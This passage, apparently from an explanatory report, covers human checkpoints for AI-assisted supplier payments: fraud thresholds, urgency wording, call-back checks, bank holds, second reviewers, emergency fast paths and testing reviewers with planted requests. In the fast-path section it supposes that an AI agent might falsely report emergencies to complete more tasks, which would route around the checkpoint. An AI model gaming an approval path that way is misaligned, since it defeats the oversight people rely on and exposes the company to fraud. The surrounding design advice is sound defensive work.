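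Nobody can judge by feel whether the chance of fraud is 0.5% or 2%, so a company should do this arithmetic in advance for categories of request and give the clerk a simple rule, such as "hold any payment over $5,000 to a new account until someone has called the supplier".

### What urgent wording adds

An urgency cue can also change p. As an invented example, suppose that 0.5% of large payment requests are bad, and that urgency wording appears in 60% of the bad requests and 15% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 requests, 50 are bad, and 30 of those are urgent. Of the 9,950 good requests, about 1,490 are urgent. So 30 of roughly 1,520 urgent requests are bad, or about 2%.

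That is above the 0.9% threshold, so the clerk should hold an urgent request if a delay would cost only $2,000. A request without urgency wording has a 0.24% chance of being bad, which is below the threshold, so the clerk can let it through.

The company would hold about 50 good requests for every bad one. The delays would cost about $3 million, at $2,000 each, and the checks would prevent about $6.8 million in losses. On these numbers the policy would save more than it cost, but a narrower one might do better, such as one that held urgent requests only when the bank details had changed.

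This reasoning depends on urgent wording being rarer in good requests than in bad ones. If half of the good requests were also urgent, an urgent request would have only a 0.6% chance of being bad, which is below the threshold. With the other figures unchanged, urgent wording stops justifying a hold once more than about 34% of good requests contain it. A company could easily pass that level at the end of the month, or all year round if its assistant calls everything urgent. Fraudsters could also learn to leave the wording out.

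Most companies will struggle to measure how much more common urgency is in bad requests than in good ones, because they have so few confirmed frauds. If 6 of a company's 10 known bad requests were urgent, the true share could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. If 15% of good requests are urgent, that makes urgency between 1.7 and 5.9 times as common in bad ones. It would have to be about 1.8 times as common to justify a hold, so the company couldn't be certain that urgent wording is enough.

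Urgency that no record supports is probably a better signal than urgency alone. Suppose it appears in half of bad requests but only 2% of good ones. If a reviewer initially put the chance that a request was bad at 0.5%, finding unsupported urgency would raise it to about 11%. The company also avoids penalising suppliers who mention a real deadline.

A true deadline has the opposite effect because it raises C, the cost of delay. At a 2% suspicion, holding the $250,000 payment is worthwhile if the delay would cost less than about $4,500. If missing the deadline would really cost $200,000, the clerk should look for a faster way to check.

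### What a pause of a few seconds can do

In a statement reprinted in the Columbus Banner Press, the FBI urges people to "Take a Beat" and resist pressure to act quickly. A company could build that advice into its software by disabling the "approve" button for a few seconds. *Restricting the Link*, by Petelka, Berens and colleagues, provides the best evidence on very short pauses. In their experiment, 1,320 people checked whether the links in 15 emails worked.

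Three of the emails contained a phishing link. When most participants moved the mouse over it, they saw a warning that showed the link's real address. For some, the link stayed disabled for two to five seconds. For others, the link in the email never worked, and they could proceed only by clicking the real address inside the warning. The researchers call this second restriction focused attention. Some participants had both restrictions.

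People who saw no warning clicked 87.5% of the phishing links. The rates for those who saw one were roughly:

| | No delay | Delay of 2 to 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The link in the email worked | 59% | 47% |
| Only the address in the warning worked | 42% | 37.5% |

Three of these four figures were reconstructed from the averages that Petelka and colleagues report across groups. The paper gives 42.1% for the plain warning, but that can't be right if the two groups without a delay averaged 50.5% and focused attention lowered the rate. The 42.1% probably belongs to the group with focused attention alone.

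On these figures, focusing attention helped more than a delay, and combining the two helped most. In the main comparison, there was no significant difference between a two-second delay and a five-second one. So a company that wants its clerk to look at the account number would probably do better to have the clerk click on the number than to briefly grey out the "approve" button.

Neither restriction seems to have made people better at telling good links from bad ones. Each participant who saw warnings also got one on a harmless link. People with a delay clicked 42.2% of the phishing links and 41.4% of the harmless links with a warning, so their d′ was about zero. With focused attention, the rates were 38.5% and 32.8%. The restrictions lowered people's denial threshold, making them more reluctant to click on anything with a warning. That helps if the software is usually right about what it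 flags, but otherwise it mostly delays honest suppliers.

The comparison is imperfect because the harmless link nearly always came after the three phishing links, and people clicked less as they saw more warnings. On the other hand, the phishing links led to the real companies' websites, and 131 participants said this had made them trust the warnings less or click through later ones. 59% said they had clicked on links because they felt safe in a study, so the click rates are probably higher than they would be in people's own inboxes.

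*URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) tested small tasks that people had to complete before they could visit a link. In a role-playing experiment with 2,673 participants, some had to pick the right address from a list, some had to highlight the domain name, and others had to type the domain they thought they were going to. A wrong answer triggered a warning. The tasks stopped participants from visiting some phishing sites. A payment screen could similarly ask the clerk to type the last four digits of the account on file and warn them if these don't match the payment. The software could compare the numbers itself, so the task is most useful where the company has no reliable record to compare with.

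A pause can also come before people see what the AI recommends. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose ingredient swaps to reduce a meal's carbohydrates, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to answer before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation.

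People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a clerk who dislikes the pause may look for a way around it. The designs also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than people who don't, so the clerks who most need help may benefit least. Not every kind of forced reflection works. In *AI Watchdog*, making people type a reply to a warning added no clear benefit.

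None of these experiments gave people new information during the pause. Someone who looks at "account ending 7731" for five more seconds still doesn't know who owns the account.

### Checking through another channel

To find that out, the clerk needs out-of-band verification, which means checking the claim through a channel that the request did not supply. Companies developed the practice largely because of business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a supplier, lawyer or executive, often from a hacked email account, and asks for a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints about this crime in 2025. Reported losses were $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint, up from a total of $2.77 billion the year before.

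The usual defence is a call-back rule. Before paying a new account, the clerk calls the supplier on a number that the company had on file before the request arrived. Details matter here:

- The clerk has to place the call. Someone who rings to "confirm" the new account could be the person who sent the email.
- The number can't come from the email, the invoice or the assistant's summary, because whoever wrote the request may have supplied it.
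- If anyone has changed the supplier's contact details recently, the clerk should use the older number or the one in the signed contract.
- The clerk should ask the supplier to read out the account number. "Did you change banks?" could get a truthful yes from a supplier whose new account is a different one.

The clerk has to check the claim "The CFO is waiting" separately, because the supplier can't confirm it. The clerk can message the CFO through the company directory and ask whether they approved a $48,000 payment to this supplier today. If the CFO says yes, the clerk still has to call the supplier, because a fraudster may have fooled the CFO too.

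No published trial seems to have measured how much fraud call-back rules prevent, though the rules are obviously sensible. The FBI's figures can't be used to estimate this, because a company that catches a fake invoice by phone loses nothing and has little reason to complain. The 90% for d in the examples above is therefore an assumption. A company that wants a measured figure will have to test its own staff.

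One FBI case shows what such a check can do, although the check came after the money was sent. In March 2025, a home buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account after getting an email that appeared to come from a title company. The FBI had the account frozen. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Luckily for the city, the criminals had reused the account, and the earlier freeze led the receiving bank to ask the Oregon bank to confirm the instructions. The instructions were fraudulent, and the Oregon bank recalled the payment.

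Companies shouldn't rely on getting stolen money back. The FBI's recovery team handled 3,900 incidents in 2025 and froze 58% of the $1.16 billion that thieves tried to take. If a company expected to recover 58% of a stolen $250,000, H would fall to $105,000 and the threshold for a hold would rise from 0.9% to about 2.1%. The urgent request with a 2% chance of being bad would then fall just below the threshold and go through. But the team's cases are a small and unrepresentative share of the million complaints the FBI received, and freezing money isn't the same as returning it. The FBI tells victims to contact their bank immediately because "time is of the essence".

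### What payment holds have achieved

Banks can also hold a payment after a customer has approved it. UK banks previously had to complete or refuse most payments by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, the law has let them take up to 72 hours longer for certain domestic payments.

HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) sets out the conditions for delaying a payment. By the end of that next business day, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the customer. It must also need the extra time to contact the customer or somebody else who could help. The bank has to tell the customer why the payment is late and what information would help, unless that would be unlawful. It also has to pay any interest or charges the delay causes.

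That last condition makes the bank bear part of C, which gives it a reason to hold only payments it really doubts. But the bank doesn't have to compensate a customer who misses a profitable investment because of the delay, so C can be much higher for the customer than for the bank. A company that designs its own holds could have the same problem if its security team decides on the holds and its purchasing team pays the late fees.

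The Treasury forecast that the law would bring a net benefit of about £115 million over ten years, within a range of £38 million to £231 million. *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (RPC, 2024), a review by the UK's Regulatory Policy Committee, shows how uncertain that forecast was. The estimated share of payments that would trigger a fraud alert ran from 0.04% to 0.24%, and an earlier estimate was much higher because of a spreadsheet error. The committee rated the plan for monitoring the law's effects "weak". It also noted that the Treasury hadn't discussed alternatives to three extra days, so other companies shouldn't treat 72 hours as a tested figure.

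No published figures seem to show how much fraud these holds have prevented. Frontier Economics (2026) independently evaluated a different policy, which requires banks to reimburse most victims, and found that losses had fallen by £73 million a year, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026). But UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported that this kind of fraud rose by 19% in 2025. It explains that Frontier Economics dated each scam by when the victim paid, while UK Finance uses the date the bank closed the claim.

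Even if everyone agreed that losses fell, it would be hard to show that the holds caused any of the fall. The FCA's *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024) notes that the reimbursement policy began on 7 October 2024, and the law on holds took effect in the same month. Comparing losses before and after that month would not separate the effects of the two.

Other evidence suggests that holds would help with some frauds more than others. PYMNTS's *Fraud Trends Put Fragmented Defenses Under Pressure* (2026) reports a survey in which 43% of scam victims had paid within an hour. A day's hold would give many of them time to think or talk to someone. But a substantial share of scams developed over weeks, and a victim who has trusted someone for a month may still trust them when the hold ends.

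Asking the payer has limits too. In the UK financial regulator's review of romance fraud, 42% of victims had hidden the real reason for a payment when their bank asked, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FCA Publishes Findings on Banks' Response to Romance Fraud* (2025). A clerk who has already told the CFO that the money is on its way might also be reluctant to admit doubts. Asking the supplier is safer because the supplier has no reason to defend the request.

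A US bill that Representative Young Kim introduced in June 2026 would apply the same idea by letting banks place longer holds on suspicious checks and wire transfers (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Give Banks Time to Investigate Suspicious Checks*, 2026).

### A second reviewer

A company might ask a second clerk to approve large payments. Suppose each clerk approves 40% of unsafe requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, both approve only 16%. But if the second clerk sees the first clerk's approval and goes along with it 90% of the time, 36% still get through, only slightly fewer than with one clerk.

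Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors or harm.

A later study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021), helps explain why. The researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. They called a check independent if the second nurse worked without help from the first, and primed if the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as what the dose should be.

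The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did one for more than 90% of them, but only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. Double-checking made no clear difference to errors for these doses. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher.

For other drugs, nurses could choose whether to double-check, and the odds of an error were 29% lower when they did. They may have paid more attention because they had decided the check was worthwhile, or nurses who ask for optional checks may make fewer mistakes anyway. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, so requiring checks that achieve nothing wastes a lot of nurses' time.

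The study is strong evidence against assuming that a primed check helps. It included only 36 independent checks, far too few to measure their effect. Independent checks are still a reasonable bet, and software can enforce independence much more easily than a busy ward can. It can send the payment to a second clerk without revealing that anyone has approved it, and withhold the first clerk's notes until both have answered.

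Two clerks who never speak can still make the same mistake if they read the same screen. Suppose a quarter of unsafe requests look perfect on the screen, so both clerks approve them, and each clerk independently approves one in five of the rest. Each clerk then approves 40% of unsafe requests, and both approve 28%, compared with 16% if their mistakes were unrelated. It would help more to give the clerks different jobs, such as having one review the request on the screen while the other calls the supplier.

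A second reviewer also delays some legitimate requests. If two clerks each independently approve 90% of legitimate payments and both have to agree, about 81% go through at first. The company can avoid some of that delay by asking for a second reviewer only when the amount is large and the account is new. A second reviewer may also make it easier to refuse a powerful person, as colleagues may have done for the nurses told to give Valium.

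### An emergency path for real deadlines

Sometimes the deadline is real and waiting would be very expensive. Suppose a factory must stop tonight, at a cost of $200,000, unless the company pays a parts supplier $250,000 by 5 pm. The request has a 2% chance of being bad, far below the 47% above which a day's hold is worthwhile. A company that insists on the hold anyway will lose a lot of money, and its staff will come to resent the checkpoint.

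The first thing to try is a faster check. At 4:20 pm the clerk still has 40 minutes, enough to make a ten-minute call and check the claim without losing the $200,000. The company should keep several phone numbers on file for each important supplier and have someone available to make these calls when the clerk is busy.

If nobody answers, the clerk can take steps that are easy to reverse, such as preparing the transfer without sending it, asking the supplier's usual contact for a few more hours, or offering a small deposit. If the only doubt is about the new account, paying the one already on file is also a good option. If the supplier really has changed accounts, the money will probably come back or reach an account the supplier still controls.

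Someone should be able to skip the normal check only after the urgent claim is confirmed, and their authority should be narrow. The company could let an on-call manager approve one named payment, up to a fixed limit, with permission expiring at 5 pm. It could rule out some actions, such as raising the assistant's own payment limit. The assistant should be able to report a deadline but never to start the emergency process itself.

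Whenever a manager skips the check, a review should start automatically. On the next working day, somebody who wasn't involved finishes the check and finds out whether the deadline was real. The review has to happen quickly because a bank has a better chance of recalling a fraudulent payment on the first day than after the next quarterly audit. The review also gives the manager a reason to be careful, even when the deadline is minutes away.

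A fast path for urgent requests may soon be used for everything. People who want a payment approved can save time by calling it an emergency, while the company bears the risk. An AI agent might do the same if reporting emergencies helps it complete more tasks. This worry is realistic because many Claude Code sessions already skip the permission prompts. If most requests take the fast path, the company has in effect removed its checkpoint while still telling auditors that it has one.

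Having no fast path would probably not prevent this. People with a real deadline would find an unofficial way round the checkpoint, such as sharing a password or asking for a permanent exemption, and nobody would review what they did. An official fast path that is hard to qualify for seems better.

The wording of a request should not affect whether it qualifies as urgent. In the factory's case, the software could require a due date from the contract and an estimate of the loss from the production team, neither of which the assistant can edit. The UK's law on payment holds takes a similar approach to preventing unjustified delays. The Treasury didn't want banks to delay whole categories of payment, so a bank needs grounds to suspect the particular payment before holding it.

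The company should also count how often people use the emergency path. Suppose last year's records show about four payments a month that couldn't have waited for a normal check. If 25 a month now go through as emergencies, around 21 of them probably could have waited. A manager should look into that, but the software shouldn't block the 26th request automatically, because it might be a true emergency. Many of the 21 may come from people who were tired of waiting three days for ordinary approval. In that case, the company would do better to speed up the ordinary check than to reprimand people for avoiding it.

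## Testing the checkpoint with planted requests

A company can count how often people use the emergency path, but its logs won't show how many bad requests the clerk approves, because a fraudulent payment may go unnoticed for months. To measure that, the company can plant harmless requests that look unsafe and see whether the clerk denies them. Anthropic's vendor did this with one dangerous command per tester. A company that also varied the wording could test whether "before 5 pm, the CFO is waiting" makes its reviewers approve more bad requests.

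### Four wordings of the same request

The test crosses the two cues, so that each payment can appear in four wordings:

| | No authority cue | Authority cue |
|---|---|---|
| **No urgency cue** | "Release $48,000 to the supplier." | "Release $48,000 to the supplier, as the CFO asked." |
| **Urgency cue** | "Release $48,000 to the supplier before 5 pm." | "Release $48,000 to the supplier before 5 pm, as the CFO asked." |

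The test says "as the CFO asked" because "the CFO is waiting" also suggests hurry, which would mix the two cues.

Everything else stays the same, including the payment amount, the evidence on the screen and the time the clerk really has. If requests with the urgency cue also arrived later in the day, the test couldn't separate the effect of the wording from that of a real shortage of time.

Each unsafe request needs a matching safe one. For example, the unsafe version of a payment request could send money to an account the company has never paid, while the safe version would send it to the account on file. The tester writes down the right answer to each before the test starts.

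Suppose the tester prepares 12 different payments, each in a safe and an unsafe version. Each reviewer sees every payment once, six safe and six unsafe. Software randomly chooses which six are unsafe and the order of all 12. Using 12 payments instead of two or three avoids the main weakness of the phishing studies, where thousands of people received only a few different emails.

The company can run all 12 test requests in one session on a training copy of the system, or slip them into the real queue. A session is quick, but half the requests are unsafe and the clerk knows no money is at stake. In the real queue, if the clerk handles 60 requests a day, one test request a week would be hidden among about 300 ordinary ones. That is much closer to normal work, but takes 12 weeks.

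### Keeping the test harmless

Approving a planted request must have no effect. The payment system should recognise test requests by a mark that the assistant can't edit, and discard any order that carries it. As a second safeguard, the unfamiliar account should be one that can't receive money. Before the test, someone should approve every planted request to confirm that nothing happens.

Even when the click itself is harmless, a planted request can cause trouble if people act on it in other ways. A careful clerk might call the supplier, warn colleagues or ask the CFO about a payment that doesn't exist. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, ran simulated phishing at a large company for 15 months. The company had to cancel one planned email, which imitated a fraudulent message from the chief executive, because it confused staff. The CFO and anyone else a clerk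 might contact should therefore know about the test. Once a clerk starts checking a planted request, the tester can step in and explain.

### What to record

For every test request, the software should log:

- the decision, which gives both the unsafe and the legitimate approval rate
- the time from opening the request to deciding
- which evidence the reviewer opened first, such as the contract or the payment history
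- how many requests the reviewer had already handled in that session
- whether the reviewer put the payment on hold, and what they checked during the hold

The tester has to decide in advance how to count a hold. A reasonable rule is to count a hold on an unsafe request as a denial, since no money has moved, and to report holds on safe requests separately as delays.

Decision time alone is easy to misread. A clerk who sees "The company has never paid this account" and denies the payment in four seconds has done well. If a clerk opens a request, answers a phone call and then approves it, the time spent on the call will make the review look thorough.

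The approval rate depends heavily on how hard the test is. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten different simulated phishing emails to staff at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, in 2023. A fake password reset fooled 1.8% of recipients, and a fake change to the vacation policy fooled 30.8%. A company that used the first email in spring and the second in autumn would see its failure rate rise about 17-fold, even if its staff were no easier to fool. Planted payment requests probably vary in difficulty too, so a company should compare approval rates only between groups that received the same mix of requests.

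### How many reviewers the test needs

Suppose reviewers approve 55% of unsafe requests without urgency wording, as people did with the barest screen in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. The company wants to detect a rise to 70%. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the test has an 80% chance of detecting a rise that large if it exists, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is:

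n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.55, p₂ is 0.70 and p̄ is their average, 0.625. The formula gives 163 decisions per group.

Decisions by the same person aren't independent, because some reviewers are stricter than others. If each reviewer judges six unsafe requests and the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.2, the correction used earlier for email templates is 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2. This doubles the number of decisions the company needs to 326 per group, which takes 55 reviewers. The test needs two groups, one that sees the urgency cue and one that doesn't, so it takes 110 reviewers in total.

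Crossing the two cues lets the company test both on the same reviewers. If it divides about 110 reviewers evenly among the four wordings, half see the urgency cue and half see the authority cue. Detecting an extra effect of 15 percentage points from combining the cues would take about four times as many reviewers.

Few companies have 110 payment clerks. Showing each reviewer three urgent and three ordinary unsafe requests reduces the number needed to about 44, because each person serves as their own comparison. This assumes that urgent wording affects everyone about equally and that its effect doesn't carry over to the next request. It might within a single session, as the faster pace in the alien puzzles persisted after the timers disappeared. Carryover is less likely when test requests are a week apart, so mixing the wordings suits the real queue better than a single session.

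With 20 reviewers in the real queue, one round of tests could reliably detect a rise of about 22 percentage points, and two rounds could detect a rise of about 16.

A small test can leave it unclear whether an intervention works, as a hospital study shows. In *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues tested whether a message designed to make staff uncomfortable about acting against their own security beliefs would help them resist a phishing email. Of the 32 people who saw the message, 14 clicked, compared with 22 of 34 in the control group. The click rate was 21 percentage points lower among those who saw the message, but the 95% interval runs from about 3 points higher to 44 points lower. Reliably detecting a 21-point difference would take about 88 people in each group.

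The safe requests may need an even bigger sample. If urgency raises legitimate approvals from 92% to 96%, detecting the change takes about 550 independent decisions per group. The company can easily get more of these decisions from its ordinary payments, nearly all of which are legitimate. When the assistant's note contains an urgency cue, the software could randomly hide the note half the time but still show any deadline from the contract.

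Six unsafe requests are far too few to judge one person. If a clerk approves three of the six, their true approval rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The results can help a company judge its checkpoint but are a poor basis for ranking clerks.

### Does testing also train people?

Failing a test may teach people less than companies often hope. The largest trials of phishing exercises suggest that it makes people only slightly more careful, and one found that it made them less careful.

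In a 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. Half the employees saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password. That half took 2,730 dangerous actions, 27% more than the 2,155 taken by the half without training. The result surprised the researchers. Some employees may have misunderstood the page. Among those who remembered it in a later questionnaire, 43% said that seeing it had made them feel safe. But only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

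The training was also voluntary, and many people don't read training pages. In an eight-month trial of 19,789 employees, Ho and colleagues compared four kinds of training page with a control group that saw only an error message. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. More than three-quarters of training sessions lasted under a minute. People who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who didn't finish, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

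Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to find out which part of the exercise helps. They sent three simulated emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. The table covers people who had failed at least one test:

| What happened after a failure | People | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
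| Training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email, with no training until a second failure | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The warning email did at least as well as the training page, although it taught nothing about phishing. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder. Interviews with 25 employees support this, since most hadn't read the training material and many already knew the warning signs. But the warning email also threatened mandatory training and went to the employee's manager, so the threat may have mattered as well. The numbers are also small, since the 7.9% is ten people and the 0.7% is one.

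Making training compulsory for people who failed twice brought no clear improvement, though there were too few of them to rule one out. The study by Tóth and colleagues had no untrained group, so it can't show whether compulsory courses work.

Other research is more favourable. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) lists several earlier experiments in which training after a mistake helped, most with between 30 and about 500 participants. Many early studies took place in laboratories, where volunteers might spend 15 minutes on material that an employee closes in seconds. Some others compared failure rates before and after training without a control group, so any improvement could have come from an easier second email rather than from the training.

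Those problems don't explain the results of *Phishing feedback* (Bender, Horn and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial with about 11,000 employees of a US health company. Among people who fell for a first phishing email, 50% of those who got no feedback fell for a second one, compared with 40% of those who learned immediately that they had failed a test. Among people who ignored the first email, a follow-up message lowered the share who fell for the second from 22% to 20%.

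That is closer to Ho and colleagues' finding than it looks. Only about 9% of the employees fell for the first email, and about 80% ignored it. The two improvements come to roughly 2.5 percentage points when averaged over the whole workforce, compared with 1.7 at the hospital system. Bender and colleagues also sent the second email only two weeks after the first, when a reminder would still be fresh, while the emails in the 15-month trial were usually further apart.

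If planted requests work the same way, they will make reviewers more alert for a few weeks without making them much better at recognising fraud. That temporary alertness could also make the test results look too good. Each reviewer's response to their first planted request is the best guide to how they behave when they haven't been tested recently.

A company can still make the feedback useful. At the Swiss company, giving feedback the next morning worked about as well as giving it immediately, so there is no need to interrupt a busy clerk. The message should identify the fact the clerk missed. It should also explain that a real request would have gone through, because otherwise the clerk may conclude that the system catches bad payments anyway. If a company is still measuring the effect of wording, it should wait until the end of the round to give feedback.

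Changing what reviewers see on the screen may help far more than training them. In the 15-month trial, the researchers also randomly varied whether simulated emails carried a warning. Employees who saw no warning took 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 in the equally large group that saw a short warning and 893 in the one that saw a detailed warning. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because only the simulated emails carried these warnings and employees could learn that a warning meant the email was fake. They are still a good reason to show reviewers a mismatched account number on the screen before turning to training.

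### What testing costs in trust

Clerks may resent an employer that tries to trick them. After years of layoffs and pay cuts, the US newspaper company Tribune Publishing caused public outrage by sending staff a simulated phishing email that promised bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000.

Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues, in *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable*, describe that case and an experiment on what makes such tests acceptable. They asked 793 people in the UK to imagine that their employer was planning a phishing simulation, and to rate it from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 10 (fully acceptable). Each person read one description, and the researchers varied its details:

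| Detail of the simulation | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Employees consent beforehand | +0.90 |
| The email promises more pay | −0.47 |
| Anyone who clicks has to attend an interview | −1.64 |
| Anyone who clicks loses their job | −3.37 |
| Anyone who clicks gets training | No clear change |

By these estimates, a simulation with consent and no consequences rates about 7.4, and one without consent in which people could lose their jobs rates about 3.1. Answers clustered at the two ends of the scale, so even a well-designed test will probably upset some people. The ratings concern an imagined phishing campaign, and real clerks might feel differently about planted payments because handling payments is part of a job they already know the company audits.

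The company can ask for consent without revealing which requests are tests. For example, it could tell clerks that for the next three months about one request a week will be a test, and that nobody will be punished for approving one. This will probably make clerks more careful, so the test may understate how many bad requests they normally approve. The comparison between the four wordings should still be fair, because the announcement affects all of them.

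Lain and colleagues' 2024 study also raises the idea of drills announced as tests, like fire drills. An announced drill would let clerks practise putting a payment on hold and calling the supplier, but it can't measure how often they miss a bad payment.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and to stop the system.

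These duties don't apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the expected date for the whole Act to apply. The high-risk list probably covers an assistant that helps decide who gets a loan, but not one that only pays supplier invoices.

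Article 14 doesn't require planted requests or set a minimum share of bad requests that reviewers must catch. Other laws or a regulator's guidance could still require evidence from such tests, so a company should check the rules for its industry. Even where no rule requires a test, its results would be much better evidence of effective oversight than a log showing that a person clicked "approve".

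### From results to changes

Suppose urgency wording raises the approval rate for unsafe requests from 55% to 70%. If the rate for legitimate requests also rises, from 92% to 96%, the reviewers' threshold for denial (c) has risen from 0.77 to 1.14, while their sensitivity (d′) has hardly changed, going from 1.28 to 1.23. If the rate for legitimate requests instead falls to 84%, d′ has dropped to 0.47, while c has stayed about the same.

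The other records help narrow down the cause, though there may be more than one. After making a change, the company should repeat the test with new payments of similar difficulty.

| Test result | Likely cause | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency wording raises both approval rates | Clerks need more suspicion before denying an urgent request | Require a hold for defined cases, such as new accounts, and show the cost of waiting |
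| Urgency wording raises unsafe approvals, lowers legitimate ones and shortens decisions | Clerks hurry | Remove countdowns, send requests earlier and move the assistant's note below the facts |
| Authority wording raises unsafe approvals, but urgency wording doesn't | Clerks trust the CFO's judgement or fear refusing | Confirm the request with the CFO through the company directory, and promise clerks in writing that they may refuse |
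| Either cue lowers both approval rates | Clerks treat the wording as a sign of fraud | Show whether records support the claim, and offer a quick way to check it |
| Unsafe approvals are high with every wording, even early in the session, and clerks rarely open the evidence | The decisive fact is too hard to find | Put the mismatch on the main screen |
| Clerks open the evidence but still approve | The evidence doesn't make the problem clear, or clerks don't know what to refuse | State the consequence in a sentence, and write firmer rules about what to deny |
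| Unsafe approvals rise late in the session | Approval fatigue | Let fixed rules and sandboxes handle routine requests, and shorten sessions |
| Clerks put most safe requests on hold | The rule for holds is too broad, or clerks fear blame | Limit holds to cases where the likely loss exceeds the cost of delay |
| The wordings show no clear difference, but the interval is wide | The test is too small | Run another round before concluding that wording is harmless |
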